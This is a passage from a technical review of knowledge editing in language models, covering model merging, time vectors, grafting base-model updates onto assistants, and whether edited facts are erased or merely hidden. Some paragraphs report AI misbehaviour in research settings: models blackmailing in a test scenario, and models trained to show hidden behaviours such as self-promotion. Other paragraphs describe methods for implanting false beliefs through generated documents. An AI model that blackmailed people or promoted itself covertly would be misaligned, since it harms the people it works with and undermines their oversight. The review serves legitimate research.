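With $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8, the model favours the right answer to both the trained question and the Australian one, which neither the original nor the fine-tuned model does. Averaging helps here because fine-tuning pushed the trained answer further than necessary. But the reworded question needs an $\alpha$ above 0.8, and the Australian question needs one below 0.8. The update affects these two questions equally strongly, so no single $\alpha$ gives the right answer to both.

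### Averaging a fine-tuned model with the original

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, tested averaging on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained only the feed-forward part of one early layer. They took up to six steps in a row on each fact, stopping sooner if its loss was already low, and went through the whole list five times. They then averaged the result with the original model and pruned the change, keeping only the largest differences in each weight matrix. They describe the edits as sequential but don't state how many they made.

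The table gives their zsRE results and their scores on CoQA and LogiQA. CoQA consists of questions about a passage, and LogiQA is a multiple-choice logic test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Reliability | Generality | Locality | CoQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 72.6 | 37.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.4 | 85.1 | 12.7 | 1.4 | 24.1 |
| LoRA | 98.1 | 73.5 | 5.3 | 69.1 | 31.0 |
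| First stage only | 99.8 | 93.3 | 36.7 | 63.6 | 24.4 |
| Both stages | 97.0 | 91.6 | 26.4 | 75.2 | 33.0 |

ROME reached a reliability of 14.5% in this test and MEMIT 3.1%. Averaging and pruning lowered the fine-tuned model's reliability by about three points but recovered most of its loss on LogiQA. Its CoQA score rose above the original model's, perhaps because the edits trained it to give short answers. Fu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for other odd gains in their results, such as MEMIT's rise from 10% to 44% on another reading test.

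Locality fell by ten points on zsRE after merging, although it should rise as a model moves back towards its original weights. It did rise on three other sets of facts, by 10 to 16 points. The merged zsRE model may have come from a different training run, because its five editing scores are identical to those the paper lists for three passes of ten steps, whereas the stated setting is five passes of six.

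Reliability fell by about three points on two of those sets. On the third, which contains counterfactual edits, it fell by 15 points, from 99.1% to 84.0%. These edits contradict what the model had learned, so averaging in the original weights moves it back towards a definite old answer. The sets differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that averaging reduces reliability most when the new fact competes with a strong old answer.

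The effect on general knowledge is less certain because the paper gives conflicting figures for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. In its main comparison, the fine-tuned model scored 79.0% before merging and 79.4% after, close to the original model's 79.6%. In a later comparison, which removes one component at a time, it scored 41.6% before and 68.4% after. Averaging without pruning raised C-Eval to 52.8% in that comparison and CoQA from 58.8 to 74.7, so most of the CoQA recovery came from averaging alone. The paper also leaves unclear how much of the update to keep. Fu and colleagues recommend a ratio of about 0.8, but their formula applies it to the original model, which taken literally would discard four-fifths of the update.

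Their comparison of training settings supports the earlier case for breadth-first training. With up to 30 steps per fact, taking all of a fact's steps in one pass gave 75.7% reliability, while 30 passes of one step per fact gave 99.8%.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the method in *SeqMMR* by merging models after successive batches of edits, and they report less forgetting of earlier batches. In GeoEdit, Feng and colleagues weight each neuron separately, which could in principle separate a rewording from a neighbouring fact when the two depend on different neurons.

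### Averaging models from different years

Older work averages two updated models with each other. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion weights, each on text from a single year, and called each resulting weight change a time vector. Vectors from nearby years pointed in more similar directions than vectors from distant years, so they tried averaging two vectors to get a model for a year in between.

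In classifying political affiliation, the models for 2015 and 2020 scored 0.69 and 0.70 on the intervening years. A model made by averaging the two scored 0.78, and models trained on the correct year scored 0.83. Averaging helped less with predicting news text, where perplexity (lower is better) was 13.84 for the better of the two end-year models, 13.77 for the averaged model and 13.65 for models trained on the correct year.

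Averaging did not produce one model that did well on every year. With the smallest T5, an equal average of all the news models had a perplexity of 34.70, slightly worse than the best single-year model at 34.45. It was far worse than a model trained on all the years together, which had a perplexity of 29.17.

Nylund and colleagues also tried to adapt a model trained for a task in one year to a later year. They took a vector learned from the later year's plain text, subtracted one learned from the earlier year's, and added the result to the model. This often improved results on the later year, especially with larger models. But rescaling the original task vector also helped on many tasks, so some of the gain did not come from the change of year.

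None of these tests required the models to state facts. Vocabulary and topics change gradually, so averaging the models for two years is a reasonable way to approximate the language of a year between them. But an office-holder changes on a single day. If one model answers "Boris Johnson" for 2021 and another answers "Rishi Sunak" for 2023, there is no particular reason to expect their average to answer "Liz Truss", who was prime minister for seven weeks in 2022.

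Later work finds the same pattern. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) averages models from equally long before and after 2014 and finds the averaged models comparable to the real 2014 model on three tasks. *TARDIS* (2025), which changes a model's activations instead of its weights, finds that interpolation between periods helps, while extrapolation beyond them sometimes collapses.

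The most detailed later test uses search models, which find documents rather than answer from stored facts. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia from December 2018 and another on Wikipedia from December 2021. On questions that mentioned 2020, the two models scored 24.6 and 26.6 out of 100 for how highly they ranked the right documents. An interpolated model scored 30.6, but the original search model, which wasn't trained for any particular year, scored 31.3. On questions that mentioned 2019, interpolation beat the original by 32.9 to 29.7. Much of the apparent gain from interpolation can therefore come from undoing specialisation in the wrong year.

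### Moving an update from the base model to the assistant

Developers usually build a chat model in two phases. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. To add new facts, a developer can train the finished assistant on them, but this risks disturbing what post-training taught it. The developer can instead train the base model on the facts and then repeat post-training.

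Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested the second approach. They trained six open base models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web text from after each model's cutoff date. Five of the six got better at answering questions about later news, and average scores on thirteen general tests changed by no more than a point. The gains remained after they repeated supervised fine-tuning on two of the models. DPO, a further stage of post-training, then reduced the gain in Llama-3.1-8B but increased it in OLMo2-7B.

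Grafting avoids the repetition. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, train the base model on the new material, take the resulting weight change $\Delta$ and add it to the existing assistant. Rearranging the sum shows why this resembles training in the original order:

$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = (\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta) + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

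The first bracket on the right is the updated base model, and the second is the change that post-training already made. For example, if a single weight is 1 in the base model, post-training adds 0.5, and the fact update adds 2, the result is 3.5 whichever change is added first.

The equation is exact, but it doesn't prove that a graft matches a model post-trained after the update. Post-training would have started from 3 instead of 1, and its gradients there might have produced a change of 0.3 or 0.8. Grafting relies on the change being much the same from either starting point. It also requires a base model and an assistant whose weights correspond one to one, so it can't move an update between unrelated models.

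*GIFT* (2026) traces similar transfers to two methods from 2024, RE-Adapt and Chat Vector, which moved the post-training change onto base models adapted to a new subject or language. Later methods moved such changes between versions of a model, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. *DKL* (2026) uses the same sum as grafting to add knowledge from a collection of documents to an assistant. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the weight changes from learning knowledge and from reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, are almost perpendicular, and offers this as a reason the sum can work. This is weak evidence, because unrelated weight changes are usually almost perpendicular too.

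### False facts on Qwen3-14B

Nutter and colleagues tested grafting with false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024 and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they mixed 10,000 generated documents that treat it as true with 5,000 ordinary documents and 5,000 instruction-following examples. They trained one LoRA update directly on the Qwen3-14B assistant. They trained another on its base model, then grafted that update onto the assistant. They began with six claims but dropped one because their training didn't reproduce its belief scores from earlier work.

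The table gives averages over the remaining five. Belief is how often the model's answers treated the claim as true. Capability is the average score on tests of science, general knowledge, instruction following and tool use.

| Measure | Untouched assistant | Trained directly | Trained directly, matched belief | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false claim | 9.8 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
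| Capability | 78.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Preference coherence | 65.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| Gap between real and made-up things | 87.3 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 80.5 |

To measure preference coherence, Nutter and colleagues had the models choose between two items at a time from a set of 500. They estimated the probability $P$ that a model prefers one item to the other and averaged $|2P-1|$ over the pairs, expressed as a percentage. Random choices would score 0 and perfectly consistent ones 100. If each model's preferences were equally strong for every pair, the scores would mean that the untouched assistant picks its preferred item about 83% of the time, the grafted one 80% and the directly trained one 65%.

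The graft installed the claims less strongly, so its side effects could be smaller because the update was smaller. To check this, Nutter and colleagues saved the directly trained model at eight points and took the earliest one whose belief on open-ended questions reached the graft's (the matched column). This happened after 25% to 38% of the training, depending on the claim. By then, the model had lost about half of its preference coherence and was worse at telling real things from made-up ones than it was at the end of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the damage.

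They also matched belief by scaling down the direct update, which is the averaging described above. Preference coherence was then 38.0, compared with 60.1 for the graft, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 63.4%, compared with 74.8% for the graft. At least in this experiment, where the developer trained the update mattered more than how much of it they kept.

### How invented things come to seem real

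The last row of the table shows what Nutter and colleagues call reality drift. They gave each model prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Tavoxidine is an invented name that does not appear in the training documents. Drift is how much the gap between real and invented things in this comparison shrinks after the update.

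The unmodified assistant gave made-up things a 5.6% chance of being real. Direct training raised this to 18.5%, and grafting raised it to 9.1%. Direct training also lowered the chance the assistant gave real things of being real, which further narrowed the gap between real and made-up things.

Nutter and colleagues found stronger drift in models they had trained on documents about hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion. After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, 53%. The grafted versions gave 25% and 18%, and the original model gave 1% and 3%.

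The documents describe invented events and organisations in the same sober style as real ones. A model can get better at predicting them by learning their claims, but also by becoming more willing to treat any unfamiliar name as real, and gradient overlap would spread that tendency to names outside the documents. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the documents do damage by interfering with what the model learned in post-training. This would explain why training the base model does less harm, but not why grafting still causes some drift.

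Putting a special tag at the start of every training document also helps. When Nutter and colleagues did this, belief in made-up things fell from 58.8% to 27.7% after direct training and from 23.2% to 9.7% after grafting, but the trained behaviour also became weaker.

### Comparing a graft with training in the original order

To test the assumption behind the equation, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. A control model received ordinary text instead of the documents. To build the graft, they took both models' weights from before post-training and subtracted the control's from the document-trained model's, which removes the effect of the ordinary text that both had seen. They then added the difference to the post-trained control.

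| Measure | Control | Trained in order | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the trained value | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 82% | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| Preference coherence | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

The graft came much closer than direct training to the model it was meant to imitate, but it was still a rough approximation. Training in order raised belief in made-up things by only 5 points, whereas grafting avoided just 34% of the drift caused by direct training. The graft also expressed the trained value far more strongly than the model it was imitating.

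A larger test by Nutter and colleagues suggests why. They used versions of Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion weights, that other researchers had trained on documents about good AI conduct. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the version trained on the documents before post-training did so 32.5% of the time after all its post-training, compared with 45% for a control. The grafted version did so 0.2% of the time. Post-training had eroded most of the documents' effect, and a graft avoids this because the developer adds it afterwards. This helps someone who wants to install a fact, but it makes a graft a poor way to predict how much of the update would survive post-training.

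### Weak grafts and untested combinations

Grafting may not work as well as direct training. On Llama-3.3-70B, Nutter and colleagues scored expression of the hidden behaviours at 27.2 at the start, 42.5 after grafting and 74.6 after direct training. A second stage of training on conversations almost closed the gap. On the 284-billion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the graft expressed the behaviour slightly more strongly than direct training, but its advantage in telling real things from made-up ones was only 2.5 points.

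They also tested whether one graft works on successive versions of an assistant, using OLMo-3-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Grafting an update learned before post-training left the final assistant's preference coherence intact, at 63.4 compared with 61.3 without the graft. Updates learned at later stages lowered it to between 32 and 44. However, the graft raised belief in the invented organisations and products from the documents only from 24% to 48%, while direct training raised it to 93%. When the models answered in their own words, a judge found this belief in none of the grafted model's replies and in 90% of the directly trained model's. Coherence may therefore have been preserved partly because the update had little effect. The matched comparison rules out this explanation for the false facts on Qwen, but they made no such comparison on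 OLMo.

The format of the training material matters too. When Nutter and colleagues trained on conversations containing bad medical advice, direct training made 15% of the assistant's answers to unrelated questions harmful. The graft had almost no effect until they multiplied it by about three. Most methods for updating facts train on questions and answers, so a developer may need to rewrite those facts as documents before grafting them. *DKL* mixes in some questions and answers but trains the model to predict the whole text, including the question, as it would for any other document. In the false-fact experiments, increasing the strength of the update quickly broke both the grafted and the directly trained models, so it is not a general remedy.

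Nutter and colleagues leave open whether several grafts work together. They trained a separate update for each false claim, and these updates could interfere with one another when added together. Grafting also doesn't subtract the weights that encoded the old fact, so the new fact has to outweigh them. A developer could learn one vector for "Keir Starmer" and another for "Andy Burnham" on the base model, then subtract the first from the assistant and add the second, but Nutter and colleagues did not test this.

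## Is the old fact erased or only hidden?

A model that stops answering "Keir Starmer" may have lost the information, or it may still hold the information but no longer express it. It may also have stopped answering that kind of question in general, in which case it will also fail on facts that nobody tried to change. Counting how often the model gives the old answer doesn't distinguish between these cases.

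An update can hide a fact without erasing it. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and its internal vector for the question gives "Starmer" a score 4 points higher than the other name, so it answers "Starmer" 98% of the time. An update leaves that vector alone but lowers Starmer's score by 6 at the output. The model now answers "Starmer" only 12% of the time, although it still computes the same internal vector. If later training on something else shrinks that reduction from 6 to 3, the model will answer "Starmer" 73% of the time.

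### Tests that separate the three cases

| Test | Fact gone | Fact hidden | Answer format lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | No wording brings it back | Some wordings may bring it back | Other kinds of question may work |
| Multiple choice | Model only guesses | Model may pick the old answer | Model may pick the old answer |
| Internal probe | Finds nothing | Finds the old answer | Finds the old answer |
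| Brief retraining on other facts | Old answer stays away | Old answer may return | Old answer returns quickly, along with unrelated ones |

Rewordings and multiple-choice questions can show that a fact survives but not that it is gone, because another wording might still bring it out. A probe looks for the fact directly in the model's activations, but the model may not use what the probe finds. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) ran a related test on image classifiers after applying 12 methods for removing a category, locating internal features specific to that category and adjusting them while the classifier ran. With most of the methods, the classifier largely recovered the category, so those methods had changed the final decision but left the features in place.

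A researcher can briefly retrain the model on data that leaves out the fact, then ask about it. The right comparison, described in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), is a model that was never trained on the fact. That model should not produce the answer after the same retraining.

Recovery after retraining on the forgotten material itself is much weaker evidence, because the model may simply learn it again. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made Yi-6B forget a set of texts, then trained it on them for one pass. With two of the forgetting methods, accuracy on those texts returned to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. Training on unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly, which is better evidence of what the model had kept. They also found that when forgetting had damaged the whole model, retraining brought the material back but special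 prompts and worked examples didn't, so failing a prompt test doesn't show that a fact is gone.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented people so that they could control which facts a model had learned. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, then on questions about details such as those people's dates of birth, and finally on questions about 20,000 others. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

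To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training. They trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half was still nearly 100% after the 150 steps, and 96% at the end of the last stage. The model couldn't have worked out one person's date of birth from another's, so it must have kept the facts and lost only the ability to give them as answers. The researchers call this ability task alignment, and its loss spurious forgetting.

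The weights support this explanation. The first 150 steps changed them in nearly the same space of directions as the earlier question training, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the lowest layers. Some algebra shows how such a change can spoil an answer without destroying information. Let a layer compute $Y = WX$, and let training add a change $\Delta W$ for which $W^{\top}\Delta W = 0$. The output then changes by $\Delta Y = \Delta W X$, and

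$$Y^{\top}\Delta Y = X^{\top}W^{\top}\Delta W X = 0.$$

The change $\Delta Y$ is perpendicular to everything the layer used to output. Later layers may process the sum $Y + \Delta Y$ incorrectly, but the old output $Y$ is still part of it. Zheng and colleagues prove their results for stacks of simple linear layers, so this is only a plausible account of what happens in a real transformer.

Their fix is to freeze the lowest layers, including the one that turns tokens into vectors. Ordinary training left accuracy on the first group at 11%. Freezing seven layers and stopping once the model had learned the new group raised it to 44%, with 99.9% on the new group. Subtracting a task vector learned from the early part of the new training gave 23% on the first group, or 31% when they let accuracy on the new group drop to 96%. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions gave 77% on the first group.

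Freezing layers helped less with fact updates. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned zsRE edits in ten successive groups, freezing one layer after the first group raised final reliability from 62% to 71%. Freezing three layers lowered it to 56%, probably because the model needed those layers to learn the new answers.

Longer training can cause losses that are harder to reverse. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on instructions for ten passes, then briefly retrained copies saved during training on ordinary web text. After this retraining, copies from early passes matched or beat the original model on two knowledge tests, MMLU and ARC. Copies from late passes still scored below it, although they again predicted ordinary text about as well as the original. The paper calls the early loss pseudo forgetting and the late loss actual forgetting.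 Some of the knowledge that seems lost in the late copies could still be hidden, because one round of retraining may not have been enough to bring it out.

### Old facts after training on false ones

Unlike those two experiments, *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) taught a model claims that contradicted old facts. Training Llama-3 8B on passages with false statements about 50 famous people lowered its accuracy on 1,051 facts about them from 65.8% to as low as 44.5%. The researchers then applied NPO, which makes chosen text less likely, to the false passages. Accuracy returned to between 63% and 65%, even though they supplied none of the correct facts.

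One version of the experiment tracked the questions that the model answered correctly before training on the false passages and wrongly afterward. NPO restored the right answer to 73% of these questions, produced a new wrong answer to 20%, and left the other answers unchanged. Gradient ascent restored only 21%. The model evidently still held the facts that NPO recovered, so a method's failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that the model has lost it.

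This survival is less surprising given that Rezaei and colleagues taught the false facts with LoRA, so deleting the update would have restored the old model. The false passages also lowered accuracy on similar questions about other people, so part of the damage was a general tendency to answer such questions wrongly. That tendency may be easier to undo than many separate replacements. When the researchers instead inserted five people's names into unrelated Wikipedia passages, accuracy on those people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method they tried raised it above 32.4%.

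In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) tried weight subtraction on the same kind of damage. They compared an ordinary task vector, learned by training the damaged model further on the false passages, with one learned from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on those passages.

| Accuracy on the original facts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the false passages | 64.8% | 49.8% |
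| After the false passages | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| After subtracting the ordinary vector | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| After subtracting the vector from the earlier copy | 64.0% | 47.8% |

The ordinary vector did almost nothing, perhaps because, like F-Learning's forgetting vector, it came from a model that had already learned the material.

The success of the other vector is weaker evidence that the old facts survived. If training moved the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \tau$, and repeating the training from the saved copy gives nearly the same $\tau$, then subtracting the repeated $\tau$ returns the model to nearly $\theta_0$. This would restore the old answers even if the damaged model had lost them completely.

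### Whether subtracted facts come back

Subtraction can leave traces that don't appear in a model's answers. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on a collection of books and then subtracted an ordinary vector for four of them. The edited model reproduced those four slightly less closely than a model never trained on them. But a test that uses word probabilities to guess whether a text was in the training data scored 0.92 on the four books with the edited model, compared with 0.45 with the model never trained on them. A score of 0.5 is chance. The test could therefore still detect the training on those books, but this doesn't show that anyone could recover particular facts from them.

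Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested directly whether subtracted knowledge returns, but in tiny two-layer networks. Each network learned to answer yes if its inputs satisfied any of several rules, each standing in for a fact, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". They removed one rule, trained the network on the others, and checked whether it could again recognise at least 80% of the cases that satisfied the removed rule. The table shows how often the networks reached that level within 60 passes, and the median number of passes among the runs that recovered.

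| How they removed the rule | Rules with separate inputs | Rules that share inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight subtraction | 83% (14 passes) | 100% (6 passes) |
| Gradient ascent | 46% (37 passes) | 83% (25 passes) |
| Training a new network on the old one's answers, without the rule | 0% | 6% (59 passes) |

Subtraction had barely changed the pattern of the weights, and later training moved them almost straight back. Gradient overlap could explain this, since training on one rule also strengthens any rule that overlaps with it. Rules that share inputs should overlap more, and they did come back sooner.

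The new networks serve as a control because they had never learned the missing rule. They failed to produce it, which suggests that training on the other rules doesn't by itself teach it. But these networks also failed to learn the rule within 60 passes when the training data included it along with the others, so they may just have been hard to change.

In language models too, a low recovery rate may only mean that the model has become worse at learning anything, as Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage*. Their defence against recovery, added to existing forgetting methods, reduced the recovery of forgotten material after harmless fine-tuning by 9.9 points on average. It also raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points, so the models had not become harder to train in general. A variant of the defence kept recovery about as low but left the models worse at learning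 new tasks than they were with no defence. A test of F-Learning would need to measure both recovery and the learning of new tasks, and it would need to do so in a language model, because the high recovery rates that Kodama and colleagues found in tiny networks may not carry over.

### Which new facts survive later training

Later training can also remove the new fact. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) changed 50 facts that each model knew well, then fine-tuned the models on data with anything related filtered out. They compared the edited facts with 100 facts that the model had held from the start. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on instructions. The editing method MALMEN uses a second network to calculate the weight changes.

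| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With MALMEN, later training removed nearly a fifth of the edited facts but hardly affected the original ones. The edits still look as durable as the original facts because they started at 100%, whereas editing alone had already lowered the original facts to about 80%. With only 50 edited facts, each of those rates has a standard error of five to seven points.

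In GPT-2 XL, how well edits survived later training depended on both the editing method and the training material. ROME and MEMIT edits survived least well after training on web text, film reviews or instructions. After training on other facts written in the CounterFact style, ROME edits survived best, while MALMEN edits survived less well than the model's original facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the format in which it was written, whereas pre-training teaches it through many different wordings.

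When an edit faded, the old fact usually didn't return. GPT-2 XL's original answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 was Microsoft. ROME changed this to Apple, with a probability of 99.2%, but after two passes of later training the most likely answer was Intel. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME erases the old fact well. This is evidence against the simple idea that the edit covers the old fact and later training uncovers it, but they looked only at the model's output, so "Microsoft" could still be hidden in the model.

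Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found both outcomes across 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. One edit changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and later training changed it to London. Another edit changed the origin of an Indian television programme to Poland, and later training restored India. New facts can be hidden too. An edit failed to make a model say that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, but the model gave that answer after unrelated fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the initial failure to other edits suppressing the answer.

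On average, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of zsRE edits by 38% of its starting value, compared with 29% for LoRA. Freezing the edited layers gave conflicting results. In Wen and Zhang's tests on GPT-2 XL, edits survived as well as original facts did when later training changed only the last few layers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Llama2, training all the layers except the edited ones removed more edits than training every layer. The Llama2 training still changed layers that feed into the edited ones or use their output, which may explain the difference.

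### The missing test for F-Learning

Falling accuracy on old answers doesn't show that F-Learning erases them. After subtraction, LLaMA2-7B named *The Wire* as Watts Humphrey's university. This error could equally mean that the fact was gone, that it was hidden, or that the model could no longer identify what kind of answer the question needed. When the forgetting step uses LoRA, anything stored in the feed-forward layers is still there.

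Because Ni and colleagues planted the old facts themselves, they could easily add a good control. They could plant a random half of the old answers, apply the subtraction, and briefly train the model on short questions about unrelated people. If the model then gave the planted answers more often than the unplanted ones, the subtraction had only hidden them. If it gave both equally rarely, still learned other facts at the normal speed, and a probe found no trace of the planted answers, erasure would be the best explanation. They could repeat the test after adding the new facts and compare the results with those of a model that had only plain fine-tuning, to see whether forgetting first makes the old answers less likely to return.

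For many updates, hiding the old fact is enough, and erasing it would do harm because the model still needs it to answer questions about the past. A developer who controls all later training can also retest the model after each round and correct any old answer that returns, although a model that states the new answer may still rank the old one as true. Hiding is not enough when the old information is private or dangerous, or when the developer releases the weights, because other people's ordinary fine-tuning could bring it back.

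## What does a contradictory update do to unrelated facts?

Replacing "Keir Starmer" with "Andy Burnham" should not change a model's answer about the capital of Peru, but in the tests described so far, updates often did change such answers. Most of those tests used facts that contradicted what the model had already learned, so we can't tell from them whether the contradiction caused the damage or whether learning anything new would have done the same. Clemente and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two.

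### Tracking 2,000 facts through two kinds of update

They first trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts from CounterFact, then on 1,000 other facts that didn't conflict with what it had learned, and finally on 1,000 statements that contradicted those 1,000 facts. Neither update concerned the original 2,000 facts, so the share the model still recalled measures the damage to unrelated knowledge. They repeated the experiment five times with different facts.

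The model still recalled about 93% of the 2,000 tracked facts after the non-contradictory update, compared with 18% after the contradictory one. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B showed the same pattern. GPT-2 XL lost many of the tracked facts even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictory answers.

Clemente and colleagues also tried to protect the tracked facts by writing new ones into little-used parts of the model. They treated each output of a weight matrix as a neuron and measured its use by adding up the gradients it had received in earlier training. During an update, they set the gradients of all other neurons to zero so that only the chosen ones could change. In the non-contradictory update, changing only the least-used neurons kept recall of the tracked facts above 98%, but the model needed more neurons to learn the new facts.

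This protection failed when the new facts were contradictory. Each cell gives the share of tracked facts that GPT-2 small kept, then the share of contradictory facts it learned.

| What the update changed | 10 facts | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| 8,000 least-used neurons | 91% / 2% | 43% / 6% | 22% / 28% |
| 20,000 least-used neurons | 74% / 75% | 32% / 59% | 8% / 100% |
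| 20,000 random neurons | 69% / 94% | 47% / 87% | 24% / 100% |
| 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients on the new facts | 60% / 99% | 54% / 97% | 20% / 100% |
| ROME | 89% / 24% | 43% / 30% | 15% / 16% |
| MEMIT | 96% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 61% / 20% |

The model usually kept the most tracked facts when it had learned almost none of the new answers. Clemente and colleagues say in summary that the share of tracked facts kept fell below 60% even when they changed only 10 to 100 facts. With 100 facts, that is true for every choice of neurons with which the model learned at least half of the new answers. With ten facts, the claim is slightly too strong, since the model kept 69% of the tracked facts when they changed 20,000 random neurons.

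The results for small batches are also odd, because full fine-tuning on ten contradictory facts did more damage than full fine-tuning on 1,000. Clemente and colleagues did not test non-contradictory updates of 10 or 100 facts, so the damage at those sizes may come partly from training repeatedly on a handful of sentences. The fair comparison between contradictory and non-contradictory updates is therefore the one at 1,000 facts.

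Even there, the amount of training differed with full fine-tuning. Each model was trained until it had learned the new facts, which took about twice as many passes through the data when the facts were contradictory. With LoRA, both kinds of update used the same settings. The models learned less from the contradictory updates but still lost the tracked facts, so longer training can't be the whole explanation.

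### New facts can damage old ones too

Fine-tuning can also do serious damage when the new facts don't deliberately contradict the old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports such damage in a model with 44 million weights. The researchers trained it on biographies of invented people, each giving six details such as a birthplace and an employer, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model became much worse at predicting details about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse.

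Zucchet and colleagues found that the model's attention patterns stayed stable while it forgot the facts. A tiny network with one hidden feed-forward layer and no attention reproduced the main results. They conclude that storing new pairs of names and details in the feed-forward layers corrupts the pairs already there.

The same thing happens in a larger model that learned its facts from ordinary text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1 to 3,000 facts that it had never answered correctly. Before training, it reliably knew the answers to 2,732 of their 21,036 test questions. After it learned 100 new facts, it could no longer answer 314 of those 2,732 questions (11%) with any of the prompts they tried.

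After learning only ten facts, the model lost 409 unrelated facts (15%). It also gave the answer "Alençon" 9,393 times across the repeated tests, whereas before training it gave no answer more than 661 times. This supports the suspicion that very small batches do damage whether or not they contradict what the model already knew.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, show that learning new facts lowers a model's accuracy on facts it already knew. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on the known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

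These results conflict with Clemente and colleagues' less than they seem to. Clemente and colleagues describe a drop of 7 points after 1,000 new facts as robustness, but it is not far from Llama's 11% drop after 100 facts or Qwen's 15-point drop after 8,000. Zucchet and colleagues also use a different measure. They follow the model's loss from the first steps of fine-tuning, and loss rises steeply when a model becomes confident in a wrong detail. Clemente and colleagues count correct answers after training.

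The word "new" also covers different situations. Zucchet and colleagues' model gave confident wrong details about people it had never seen. Llama refused to answer only 3,189 of the test questions, so it must have been giving wrong answers to at least three-quarters of the 14,373 facts that Pletenev and colleagues classed as unknown. In both cases, training on the new fact had to lower the probability of an answer the model already favored, as a contradictory update does, though the model was usually less confident in that answer. Clemente and colleagues' non-contradictory facts appear to have been mostly true statements from CounterFact. GPT-2 may already have partly learned some of these, and those should be the easiest to add.

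Contradiction is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, depending on how much probability the model gives to a different answer. The other three studies show that an update that contradicts nothing can still be unsafe. They don't refute Clemente and colleagues' contrast between new and contradictory facts, because none of them compares the two in the same model.

### How much of the collapse can interference explain?

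Kaplan and colleagues also examined which new facts cause a model to forget old ones. They made up places and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After training on a million places with realistic names, the model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 points. With codes, it fell by at most 4 points, however many facts they added.

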